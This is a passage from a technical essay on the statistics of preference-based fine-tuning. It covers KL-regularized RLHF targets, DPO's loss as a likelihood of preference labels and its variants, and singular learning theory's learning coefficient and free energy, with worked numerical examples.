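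The square-root relation between reward and divergence, which Korbak and colleagues left unexplained, holds for π* close to the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact law for the gain in reward at any divergence. They start from log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging this under π*, averaging it again under π_ref, and subtracting gives

gain = β · [ KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) ]

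In the three-response example at β = 1, the gain is 1.0196 − 0.4 = 0.6196, and the two divergences are 0.3352 and 0.2844. If the reward is normally distributed with variance v under the reference policy, the two divergences are equal and the gain is exactly √(2v · KL). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a square-root upper bound for rewards without heavy tails.

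Even so, seeing this pattern in training is weak evidence that training approximates a posterior. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw roughly the same pattern at large divergences in reinforcement learning runs with no KL penalty.

### Does training reach the target?

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of the penalty in these experiments. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones, so they could measure both the reward being optimized and the "true" reward. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher optimized reward than runs without one, but not a higher true reward. The penalty's effect on true reward was like that of stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could be particularly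 sensitive to the training settings.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* takes the result as a sign that it may not matter much whether the penalty is explicit, though it acknowledges that the proof of convergence to a posterior doesn't cover early stopping. The data don't fully support that inference. The Bayesian claim is about the whole distribution, and two policies with the same true reward and the same divergence from the reference can still produce different texts.

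Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a more direct test. The target π* has the highest reward that any policy can attain at its divergence from the reference policy, so a policy with less reward at the same divergence is not π* for any β. They estimated the highest reward at each divergence by drawing 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely. Even after an extensive search for good settings, the policies trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO had rewards well below the estimated maximum at every divergence tested.

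Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to it without training the policy. At the far end of the frontier, this method needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed system. The result for DPO is the least surprising, since DPO learns from the preference data and doesn't use the reward model that scores it, whereas PPO and GRPO train on that model's rewards.

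Systems trained without the penalty have no such target. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that operate a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Developers of such agents now worry more about drift between the policy that generated the training samples and the policy being updated. Controlling that drift does not bring π_ref back into the objective.

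Even without a KL penalty, the starting model could act as a prior. Among policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model is the starting model conditioned on answering correctly. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, π* also approaches this policy as β goes to zero. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the original model, and that the divergence from that model predicts how much it forgets. If unpenalized training always found the closest policy that answers correctly, it would arrive at the same Bayesian conditional.

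The mix of correct answers shows whether a trained policy matches the posterior π*, because π* keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. Some loss of variety is consistent with the posterior, since moving probability from wrong answers to right ones reduces the total spread. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) separates this kind of loss from other kinds, and argues that it cannot account for all the losses other researchers have measured. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies in many domains that settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions, which is a departure from the posterior.

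*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without an explicit KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of the penalty coefficient β on a model with half a billion weights. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.931, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, it solved 20.7% with the same β, compared with 81.6% for a method that instead rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training.

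Low accuracy of this kind can occur even if training reaches π*, because the prior may be weak and the KL penalty substantial. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.3, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 28. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time, π* is right only 22% of the time.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. KL(π‖π*) penalizes a policy more for writing texts that are improbable under π* than for omitting some of the texts that are probable under it. This can be only part of the explanation, because the direction matters only if the network cannot represent π* or its training is incomplete.

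Training also affects behaviour that the formula for π* leaves out. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions to train models to favour one side of a cultural-value disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, then tested them on other questions. The favoured side dominated the models' ordinary answers after training, as π* would predict for questions like those in training. But the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt explicitly told them to. With RLHF on Llama-3.1 and with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, this loss was greater when the KL penalty was weaker. In most failures, the models could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view.

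The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, but its existence is still a problem for the Bayesian account. The formula for π* gives each prompt its own target, independent of all the others, so it cannot describe how training on some questions changes the answers to different ones. That change happens because all prompts share the same weights.

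## What is DPO's loss a likelihood of?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the formula for the target policy. DPO's loss is a negative log-likelihood in the ordinary statistical sense, the negative log of the probability that a model gives to observed data. The data are the labels that people put on pairs of responses, not the responses themselves.

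### From the target policy to a loss on comparisons

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − β · log( π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) )

DPO puts the trainable policy π_w in the place of π* and adjusts the weights until the formula predicts people's choices. The quantity r̂(y) = β · log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward. If y⁺ is the response that a person preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected, the margin is m = r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻), and the loss for that comparison is

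−log σ(m)

A reward model has the same loss, with the network's output in place of the implicit reward. Training starts at π_w = π_ref, where every margin is zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. Each gradient step pushes log π_w(y⁺) up and log π_w(y⁻) down in proportion to σ(−m), so the pairs the policy orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

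In the three-response example at β = 1, the target policy's implicit rewards are −0.684 for A, 0.316 for B and 1.316 for C. These are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, minus log Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt are interchangeable here, and exactly one function in each such group has Z = 1. That function has the form β · log(π/π_ref), so writing the reward this way loses nothing, as long as π can be any distribution.

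Every policy is also the target policy for its own implicit reward, since π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) equals π_w(y). We can therefore describe any DPO-trained model as a posterior over responses, but the same description fits an untrained or badly trained model, so we can distinguish them only by how well they fit the labels.

### A likelihood of labels

Suppose the dataset has n pairs, each with one label. The Bradley–Terry model treats each label as the toss of a coin whose bias depends on the margin. If the tosses are independent, the probability of all the labels, given the pairs and the weights, is

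L(w) = σ(m₁) · σ(m₂) · … · σ(mₙ)

The DPO loss is −log L(w), divided by n. This is logistic regression with a neural network inside it, where the prompt and the two responses are inputs and the preference label is the outcome. A policy that almost never produces either response in a pair can therefore have the same DPO likelihood as one that almost always produces one of the two. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, minimizes −log π_w(y), which measures how probable the model makes a response.

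Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remark that DPO's minimizer is not strictly a maximum-likelihood estimate, because the pairs come from the reference policy rather than the policy being estimated. This would be a problem for a likelihood of responses, but not for a likelihood of labels, because the probability of drawing a pair doesn't depend on w and drops out of the maximization. The choice of pairs affects only what can be learned from the labels.

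The role of π_ref becomes clear from the log-odds of a label:

β · log( π_w(y₁) / π_w(y₂) ) − β · log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) )

For a given pair, the last term is a known number. Statisticians call such a term an offset. A prior on weights would enter the calculation only once, and its influence would usually fade as labels accumulated. The offset appears in every factor of L(w) and never fades. If a share p of people prefer y₁ to y₂, then with unlimited labels the best policy satisfies a formula that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use:

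π(y₁) / π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Training also starts from the reference policy's weights, but a starting point isn't a prior distribution either. DPO searches for the single w with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian would multiply L(w) by a prior on weights and keep the whole resulting distribution, but DPO's derivation doesn't provide that prior.

Whether the offset is correct depends on what the labels reflect. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers labels whose odds follow the ratio π*/π_ref, so the labels describe how the reference policy should change. It proves that, for such labels, the log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers π*, assuming the comparisons cover every possible response. If the odds follow π* itself, the correct loss omits π_ref.

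The likelihood also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single number describes each response. In the example, 73% of people prefer B to A and 73% prefer C to B, so the model requires that 88% prefer C to A. Real preferences can violate this, and majorities can even prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) tested four responses, one of which beat each of the others 75% of the time. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, DPO settled on a different response, which lost to two of its rivals 75% of the time but beat the third 99% of the time. It did so because the Bradley–Terry fit gives great weight to a near-certain win.

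The comparisons may also be dependent. When an InstructGPT contractor ranks four responses, the ranking determines six pairwise comparisons. Six independent comparisons would have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of these correspond to a ranking, so multiplying six Bradley–Terry factors doesn't give the ranking's probability. The Plackett–Luce model does, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for that model.

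### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose that people in the three-response example compare only A and C. Their rewards differ by 2, so 88.1% of people prefer C. With many labels, the likelihood is highest when the margin of C over A is 2, which requires

π(C) / π(A) = (0.1 / 0.7) · e² = 1.056

The probability of B does not appear in the likelihood at all. The last three policies in this table have the required ratio, so the labels cannot distinguish them:

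| Policy (A, B, C) | Average DPO loss | KL-regularized objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.700, 0.200, 0.100) | 0.693 | 0.400 |
| Target (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 0.365 | 0.684 |
| Almost never B (0.482, 0.010, 0.508) | 0.365 | 0.410 |
| Mostly B (0.049, 0.900, 0.051) | 0.365 | −0.187 |

The policy that mostly writes B minimizes the DPO loss, but it does worse than the reference policy on the objective from which DPO was derived. It also gives C a lower probability than the reference policy does, even though people preferred C.

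Adding the same constant to log π_w(y⁺) and log π_w(y⁻) leaves the loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. With a reward model, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the resulting policy, because the normalizing constant Z cancels it. But a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so raising or lowering the log-probabilities of both compared responses moves probability from or to the other responses.

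Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair. Guo and colleagues suggest that forgetting is partly responsible. A fine-tuned model starts out giving sensible responses far more probability than gibberish, and once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses is wide enough, the loss provides almost no gradient to restore any of that advantage lost in training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a different explanation. It constructs a case in which DPO leaves every response in the preference data less probable than under the reference policy. Because the set of available policies is restricted in this case, fitting the compared responses also wrongly changes the implicit rewards of the others.

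Almost every response is in B's position. The Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has 170,000 pairs, with only two responses to each prompt. How training affects the other possible responses depends on how the network generalizes.

A reward model trained on the same labels would be no better informed about B. The policy that mostly writes B is the target policy for a reward function that gives B a reward of 4.17 instead of 1, and this function predicts the labels comparing A with C just as well. Since the labels don't determine B's reward, it depends on how the reward network generalizes in RLHF and how the policy network generalizes in DPO.

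Guo and colleagues propose a remedy based on splitting the loss in two. For a single comparison, the split amounts to the identity

−log σ(m) = −m/2 + KL(½ ‖ σ(m)) + log 2

where the middle term is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m). The first term favours a wide margin. The middle term penalizes a margin in either direction and doesn't depend on who won, so it can also cover responses that nobody labelled. Guo and colleagues prove that if it covers all of them and an optimum exists, every uncompared response keeps the same ratio to its reference probability. In the example, B's implicit reward would then lie between those of A and C. Their practical method treats all the uncompared responses as a single item. The added terms act somewhat like a prior centred on π_ref, but they apply to policies and not directly to weights, and the complete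 loss is no longer a likelihood of the labels.

### When every label agrees

Now suppose a single person compares A and C and prefers C. At β = 1, a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 and makes C about as probable as A. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.007 and makes C 21 times as probable as A. A margin of 10 gives a loss of 0.00005 and makes C about 3,100 times as probable. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin maximizes the likelihood. With a larger β, a given change in the policy produces a larger margin, which slows the policy's drift toward C but doesn't stop it.

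As Azar and colleagues point out, the KL penalty therefore has no effect on the policy DPO converges to when preferences are unanimous. Small samples make unanimity common even when people disagree. If 88.1% of people prefer C, five labels will all favour it 53% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Among responses linked by comparisons, a finite maximum exists only if each group has at least one win over the other for every way of splitting the responses into two groups. A dataset that uses new responses for every pair and labels each pair once never meets this condition.

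The experiment demonstrating the effect used three responses, a freely adjustable policy and one label per pair, with the labels ranking the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response at every KL coefficient tested.

A language model shares its weights across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the margins finite. If the network can order every pair as labelled and keep widening the margins, the likelihood again has no maximum. The result then depends on the learning rate and on when training stopped, so calling it a maximum-likelihood estimate is misleading. This also matters for any theory about the weights near a minimum of the loss, because in this case the loss has no minimum.

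A reward model faces the same problem, since its best-fitting rewards would also be infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work as intended. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Up to a constant factor, the loss is (m − ½)², so the best margin m for a single label is exactly ½. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often, IPO makes the winner 1.6 times as probable as the loser at β = 1 and 148 times as probable at β = 0.1. The KL coefficient β again controls how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) identifies this as the property that DPO's minimizer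 lacks.

IPO doesn't fix the problem of uncompared responses. In Azar and colleagues' example with three responses, one of which nobody compares, IPO's loss has infinitely many minimizers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism. IPO constrains the ratio between two compared responses but not their individual probabilities, and real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to determine the policy.

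Label smoothing is another remedy. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, suggested allowing for a proportion ε of wrong labels by using the loss

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

At ε = 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.20. This margin is finite, but the resulting policy can still be extreme. At β = 0.1, the policy makes the winner about 3.5 billion times as probable as the loser if the two were equally probable under the reference policy.

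### Which losses are still likelihoods?

A loss is a negative log-likelihood of the label only if exp(−loss), summed over all possible labels, equals 1 at every margin. DPO's loss meets this condition because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the sum is 1 when the margin is 0 but 0.867 when it is 2, so the smoothed loss is not a negative log-likelihood of the label. It is the average DPO loss on invented data in which each pair has ten labels, nine as recorded and one reversed.

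For labels that flip with probability ε, Chowdhury and colleagues write the exact likelihood of the recorded label as (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m). This passes the test, but for a single label it keeps rising towards 1 − ε as the margin m grows, so no finite margin maximizes it. The smoothed loss is an upper bound on the negative log of this likelihood.

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, uses a loss that, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The loss is built from what they call un-normalized probabilities, which can exceed 1. At ε = 0.1 and a margin of 2, for example, one of them is 1.10. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, robust DPO withstood noisy labels better than DPO or label smoothing. But its loss for a single label falls without limit as the margin grows, so it corrects for noise but does not supply the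 missing maximum.

The loss still corresponds to a likelihood when the model allows ties. Chen and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with two older models, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, in which a comparison can end in a win, a tie or a loss. In the Rao–Kupper model, a response wins with probability σ(m − α), where m is its margin and α is a threshold below which people struggle to notice a difference. With α = log 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the better one wins with probability 0.711, ties with probability 0.246 and loses with probability 0.043, which sum to one. The likelihood of a win still keeps rising as the margin grows, but the likelihood of a tie is highest at a margin of zero.

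Developers usually discard pairs whose responses are similar in quality. Chen and colleagues found that adding such pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, lowered performance in translation and summarization but kept the policy closer to the reference. With the tie models, they could add the pairs without the drop.

| Loss for one label | Likelihood of the label? | Best margin |
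|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | None |
| Exact flip model, ε = 0.1 | Yes | None |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | No | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | No | None |
| IPO | No | 0.5 |
| Rao–Kupper, a win | Yes | None |
| Rao–Kupper, a tie | Yes | 0 |

*Generalized Preference Optimization* places DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family of losses. SLiC's hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a threshold, also fails the test. A loss that fails can still define a Gibbs posterior over weights, but that posterior doesn't come from a probability model of the labels.

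### When do DPO and RLHF give the same policy?

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy can be any distribution and the comparisons determine the reward. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimizer, a condition that rules out unanimous preferences. Both methods then find the same best-fitting rewards, even if those rewards fit poorly.

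*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) extends the result to networks. Suppose the reward model can represent all the functions log π_w that the policy network can produce, and no others. If the policy network can also represent the best unrestricted policies, DPO and RLHF have the same set of optima, so training a reward model and then a policy gives the same maximum-likelihood fit as training the policy directly.

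In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that the two methods share an optimum only if a further condition holds, which is that the RLHF-optimal policy makes the preferred response more probable than the rejected one for every pair. The three-response example casts doubt on this. People prefer B to A, but the target policy writes A more often (0.353 against 0.274) because the reference policy gives A a much higher probability (0.7 against 0.2). With unlimited labels, DPO still recovers the target's ratio, π(B)/π(A) = (0.2/0.7) · e = 0.777. The two methods therefore seem to share an optimum even when the condition fails, and the condition seems to determine only whether that optimum agrees with the majority. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response when the condition fails.

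Their warning about the loss is sound, though. Suppose training starts from the reference policy and raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.2 while lowering that of A from 0.7 to 0.6. The loss on the label "C beats A" falls from 0.693 to 0.357, yet the policy still writes A three times as often as C. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints that require the policy to favour the preferred response.

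**Limited networks.** Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimization, but with networks that may be unable to represent the true reward or the target policy. They judge each method by the KL-regularized objective under the true reward:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
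|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

When neither network is adequate, the methods still perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the implicit rewards that the policy network can produce. This result does not assume that the target is realizable, because the reward model is matched to log(π_w/π_ref) rather than log π_w.

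The small network that always keeps B twice as probable as C shows why a limited policy favours RLHF over DPO. Given the true rewards at β = 1, RLHF sets the probability of A to 0.381 and reaches an objective of 0.6087. DPO's result depends on which pairs people label. If they label all three pairs equally often, DPO sets the probability of A to 0.360 and reaches 0.6078. If the pairs come from the reference policy, it sets the probability to 0.396 and reaches 0.6083. The differences are small here, but more data doesn't remove them. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which draws pairs from the policy as it trains, doesn't always close the gap either.

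With limited data, the methods can also differ when both networks are adequate. A reward model scores a finished text, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability of the first token has to reflect the rewards of every possible continuation, averaged using the reference policy. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the policy must learn a quantity that depends on many more. They prove that the squared error of a reward model can shrink like k · log(d)/n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n once n is roughly d² or more.

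The faster rate requires an estimator that searches over sets of k features, which is usually impractical. For a practical estimator, the bound is √(k log(d)/n). When n is as large as the DPO result requires, this bound is larger than d/n, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator.

Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with a GPT-2 with 774 million weights, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured RLHF, and weakening the reward model favoured DPO, as the theory predicts. When they cut the number of labelled pairs from 9,000 to 1,000, a reward model degraded less than DPO's implicit reward.

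*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested its equivalence result on summarization. The reward model and the policy started from the same network and used the same human labels. Offline DPO trained on those labels directly. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the offline model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and the online model's 56.1%, after the same number of gradient steps. With a policy twice the size, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

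*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn from fewer labels, and the later training only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. This fits Shi and colleagues' result on limited data.

Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite ordering in a test on film reviews, where DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model, but that cannot fully explain it, because DPO also outperformed PPO with access to the true reward. PPO's optimization therefore probably fell short of the best policy.

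## What does singular learning theory say, and what does it assume?

Given a prior on weights, DPO's likelihood would define a posterior over weights. Singular learning theory describes where such a posterior concentrates as data accumulate. Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the late 1990s using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Its central result expresses the posterior probability of a region of weight space in terms of how well the region's best weights fit the data and the volume of nearby weights that fit almost as well.

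### The model, the truth and the prior

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a model, a truth and a prior. The model p(z | w) gives the probability of a data point z under each setting w of the d weights. The truth q(z) is the distribution from which the n data points are drawn independently. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over weights.

The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the data:

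Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(zᵢ | w)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is therefore exp(−n · Lₙ(w)), and by Bayes' rule the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w)). As n grows, Lₙ(w) converges to its expected value, L(w). If w₀ is a setting that minimizes L, the excess loss of any other setting is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), which is never negative. When the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, K(w) is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model.

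### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how quickly the distribution changes as the weights move in each direction, and it is positive definite when that rate is nonzero in every direction.

In a regular model, the excess loss around the best weights is shaped like a bowl, and the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For example, a model of a coin might have one weight a and give heads a probability of σ(a). If the coin is fair, the posterior for a has a standard deviation of about 0.2 after 100 tosses and about 0.02 after 10,000.

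The small network that gives response A a probability of σ(ab) behaves differently. If p = σ(ab), its Fisher information matrix is p(1 − p) times

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b² | ab |
| b | ab | a² |

The determinant is proportional to b² · a² − (ab)², which is zero for every a and b because moving along a curve of constant ab leaves the policy unchanged. A model that fails either condition for regularity is singular. Here, a posterior spread along a curve of constant ab does not resemble any Gaussian on the plane.

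Singular models are common. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) states that models with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are generally singular. Neural networks have layers, so the classical theory of Gaussian posteriors does not cover them.

### The learning coefficient

Counting weights overstates the complexity of a singular model, because some combinations of weights do nothing. Watanabe's replacement measures how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose excess loss is below ε. As ε approaches zero,

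V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(k−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number k is its multiplicity. A lower λ means that more volume remains at small ε.

For example, suppose a model describes two fair coins with separate weights, so that the first lands heads with probability σ(a) and the second with probability σ(b). Near the optimum, its excess loss is about (a² + b²)/8. Constant factors don't affect λ, so we can use a² + b². The weights with a² + b² < ε form a disc of area πε, which gives λ = 1 and k = 1. This λ is the regular value, d/2 with d = 2.

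Now take the network σ(ab) and suppose that A and B are equally common. The excess loss is about a²b²/8, which is zero whenever a or b is zero. The condition a²b² < ε means |ab| < √ε, so the good weights form a cross around the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · (−log ε)

The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and k = 2. The table shows how much of the square each set occupies:

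| Allowed excess loss ε | a² + b² < ε | a²b² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

A single weight a with excess loss a² has λ = 1/2, because the weights with excess loss below ε fill an interval of length 2√ε. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives rules for finding λ when we combine functions of separate weights. If we add the functions, their coefficients add, so a² + b² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If we multiply them, the product has the smaller of their coefficients, so a²b² has λ = 1/2.

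Most excess losses don't separate like this. For those, the theory uses Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic excess loss into a product of powers. The change of coordinates also rescales volume by some factor. If a coordinate u appears as u^(2s) in the excess loss and as u^h in that factor, its ratio is (h + 1)/(2s). The smallest ratio is λ, and k is the number of coordinates that attain it. For the disc, polar coordinates turn a² + b² into r² and the area element into r · dr · dθ, so s = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1 again.

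Watanabe calculates that λ = 3/4 for a neural network with three weights and an excess loss of (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. A regular model with three weights would have λ = 3/2.

Exact learning coefficients are hard to obtain for realistic networks. Lau and colleagues could check their work only against deep linear networks, where each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, because Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact coefficients for those. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still derives only upper bounds for three-layer networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones.

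### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's λ describes the whole weight space, but training ends at one point. Lau and colleagues therefore apply the same definition to a small ball around a local minimum w* of the loss. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*). When k = 1, halving an already small error tolerance requires about λ(w*) more bits to specify the weights.

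Weights that are equally good can have different LLCs. In one of Lau and colleagues' examples, the excess loss is a²b⁴, which is zero on both axes. Near the point a = 0, b = 1, it behaves like a², so the LLC is 1/2. Near a = 1, b = 0, it behaves like b⁴, so weights with excess loss below ε satisfy roughly |b| < ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. A Bayesian posterior will therefore concentrate around the axis b = 0, although weights on both axes fit the truth perfectly.

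The LLC doesn't depend on which coordinates we use for the weights. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which changes c but not the exponent. Older measures of how flat a minimum is use the curvature of the loss, and they can change when we merely rescale the network's weights.

A low LLC means "simple" only in a narrow sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs

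w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a huge random lookup table. If f₂ is the truth, the best weight is w = 0. Near that weight, the output changes in proportion to w⁸ and the squared error in proportion to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the truth, the best weight is w = 1, where the squared error grows quadratically and λ = 1/2. The lookup table has the lower coefficient because of how the model uses its weight. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are less arbitrary, since their weights act more like source code than like a dial between two finished programs. They offer this only as an intuition.

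### The free energy formula

For a region U of weight space around w*, the free energy is

Fₙ(U) = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w)) dw, with the integral taken over U

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Watanabe's formula for large n is

Fₙ(U) = n · Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) · log n − (k − 1) · log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The first term measures how well the region fits the data, and the second penalizes its complexity. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and the first two terms become the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still use to compare models.

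The logarithm comes from the volume law. After factoring out exp(−n · L(w*)), the integrand is roughly exp(−n · K(w)), which is close to 1 where the excess loss K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The integral is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(k−1). Its negative logarithm is λ · log n − (k − 1) · log log n, up to a constant. We can check this for the disc, where the integral of exp(−n(a² + b²)) over the plane is exactly π/n and its negative logarithm is log n − log π.

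This argument replaced the measured loss Lₙ with its expected value L, and most of the difficulty in the proof is in justifying that step. Under the theory's conditions, the sampling noise in the measured excess loss is about √(K(w)/n). Where K(w) is near 1/n, the noise is also near 1/n, so it changes the free energy only by a bounded amount.

The learning coefficient λ also helps determine the expected loss on new data, which is about L(w₀) + λ/n if the model's predictions are averaged over the posterior. Watanabe points out that in singular models, the single best-fitting weights predict less well than this average. The λ/n result therefore does not describe the error of a single trained policy.

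All of these formulas hold as n grows while the model stays fixed. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, warn that the formulas therefore don't directly apply to models with far more weights than data points. A language model with billions of weights, trained on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, is such a model. Wang and Yang prove bounds for finite n that still depend on λ. These bounds limit the average excess loss under the posterior, which is useful for guaranteeing accuracy, but they don't determine which of two regions the posterior occupies.

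### When the posterior moves to a more complex solution

Suppose two regions of weight space each contain a good solution. One solution is simple but slightly inaccurate, and the other is more accurate but has a higher LLC. Subtracting their free energies gives the log-odds in favour of the simple one:

log( P(simple) / P(complex) ) ≈ (gap in λ) · log n − (gap in loss) · n

Because n eventually outgrows log n, the complex solution must win in the end. The two are level when

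n / log n = (gap in λ) / (gap in loss)

If the coefficients differ by 5 and the losses by 0.01, then n/log n = 500, and solving numerically gives n ≈ 4,170.

| Samples n | Complexity advantage of simple, 5 · log n | Accuracy advantage of complex, 0.01 · n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 10 | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 1 for simple |
| 4,000 | 41.5 | 40 | 4 to 1 for simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
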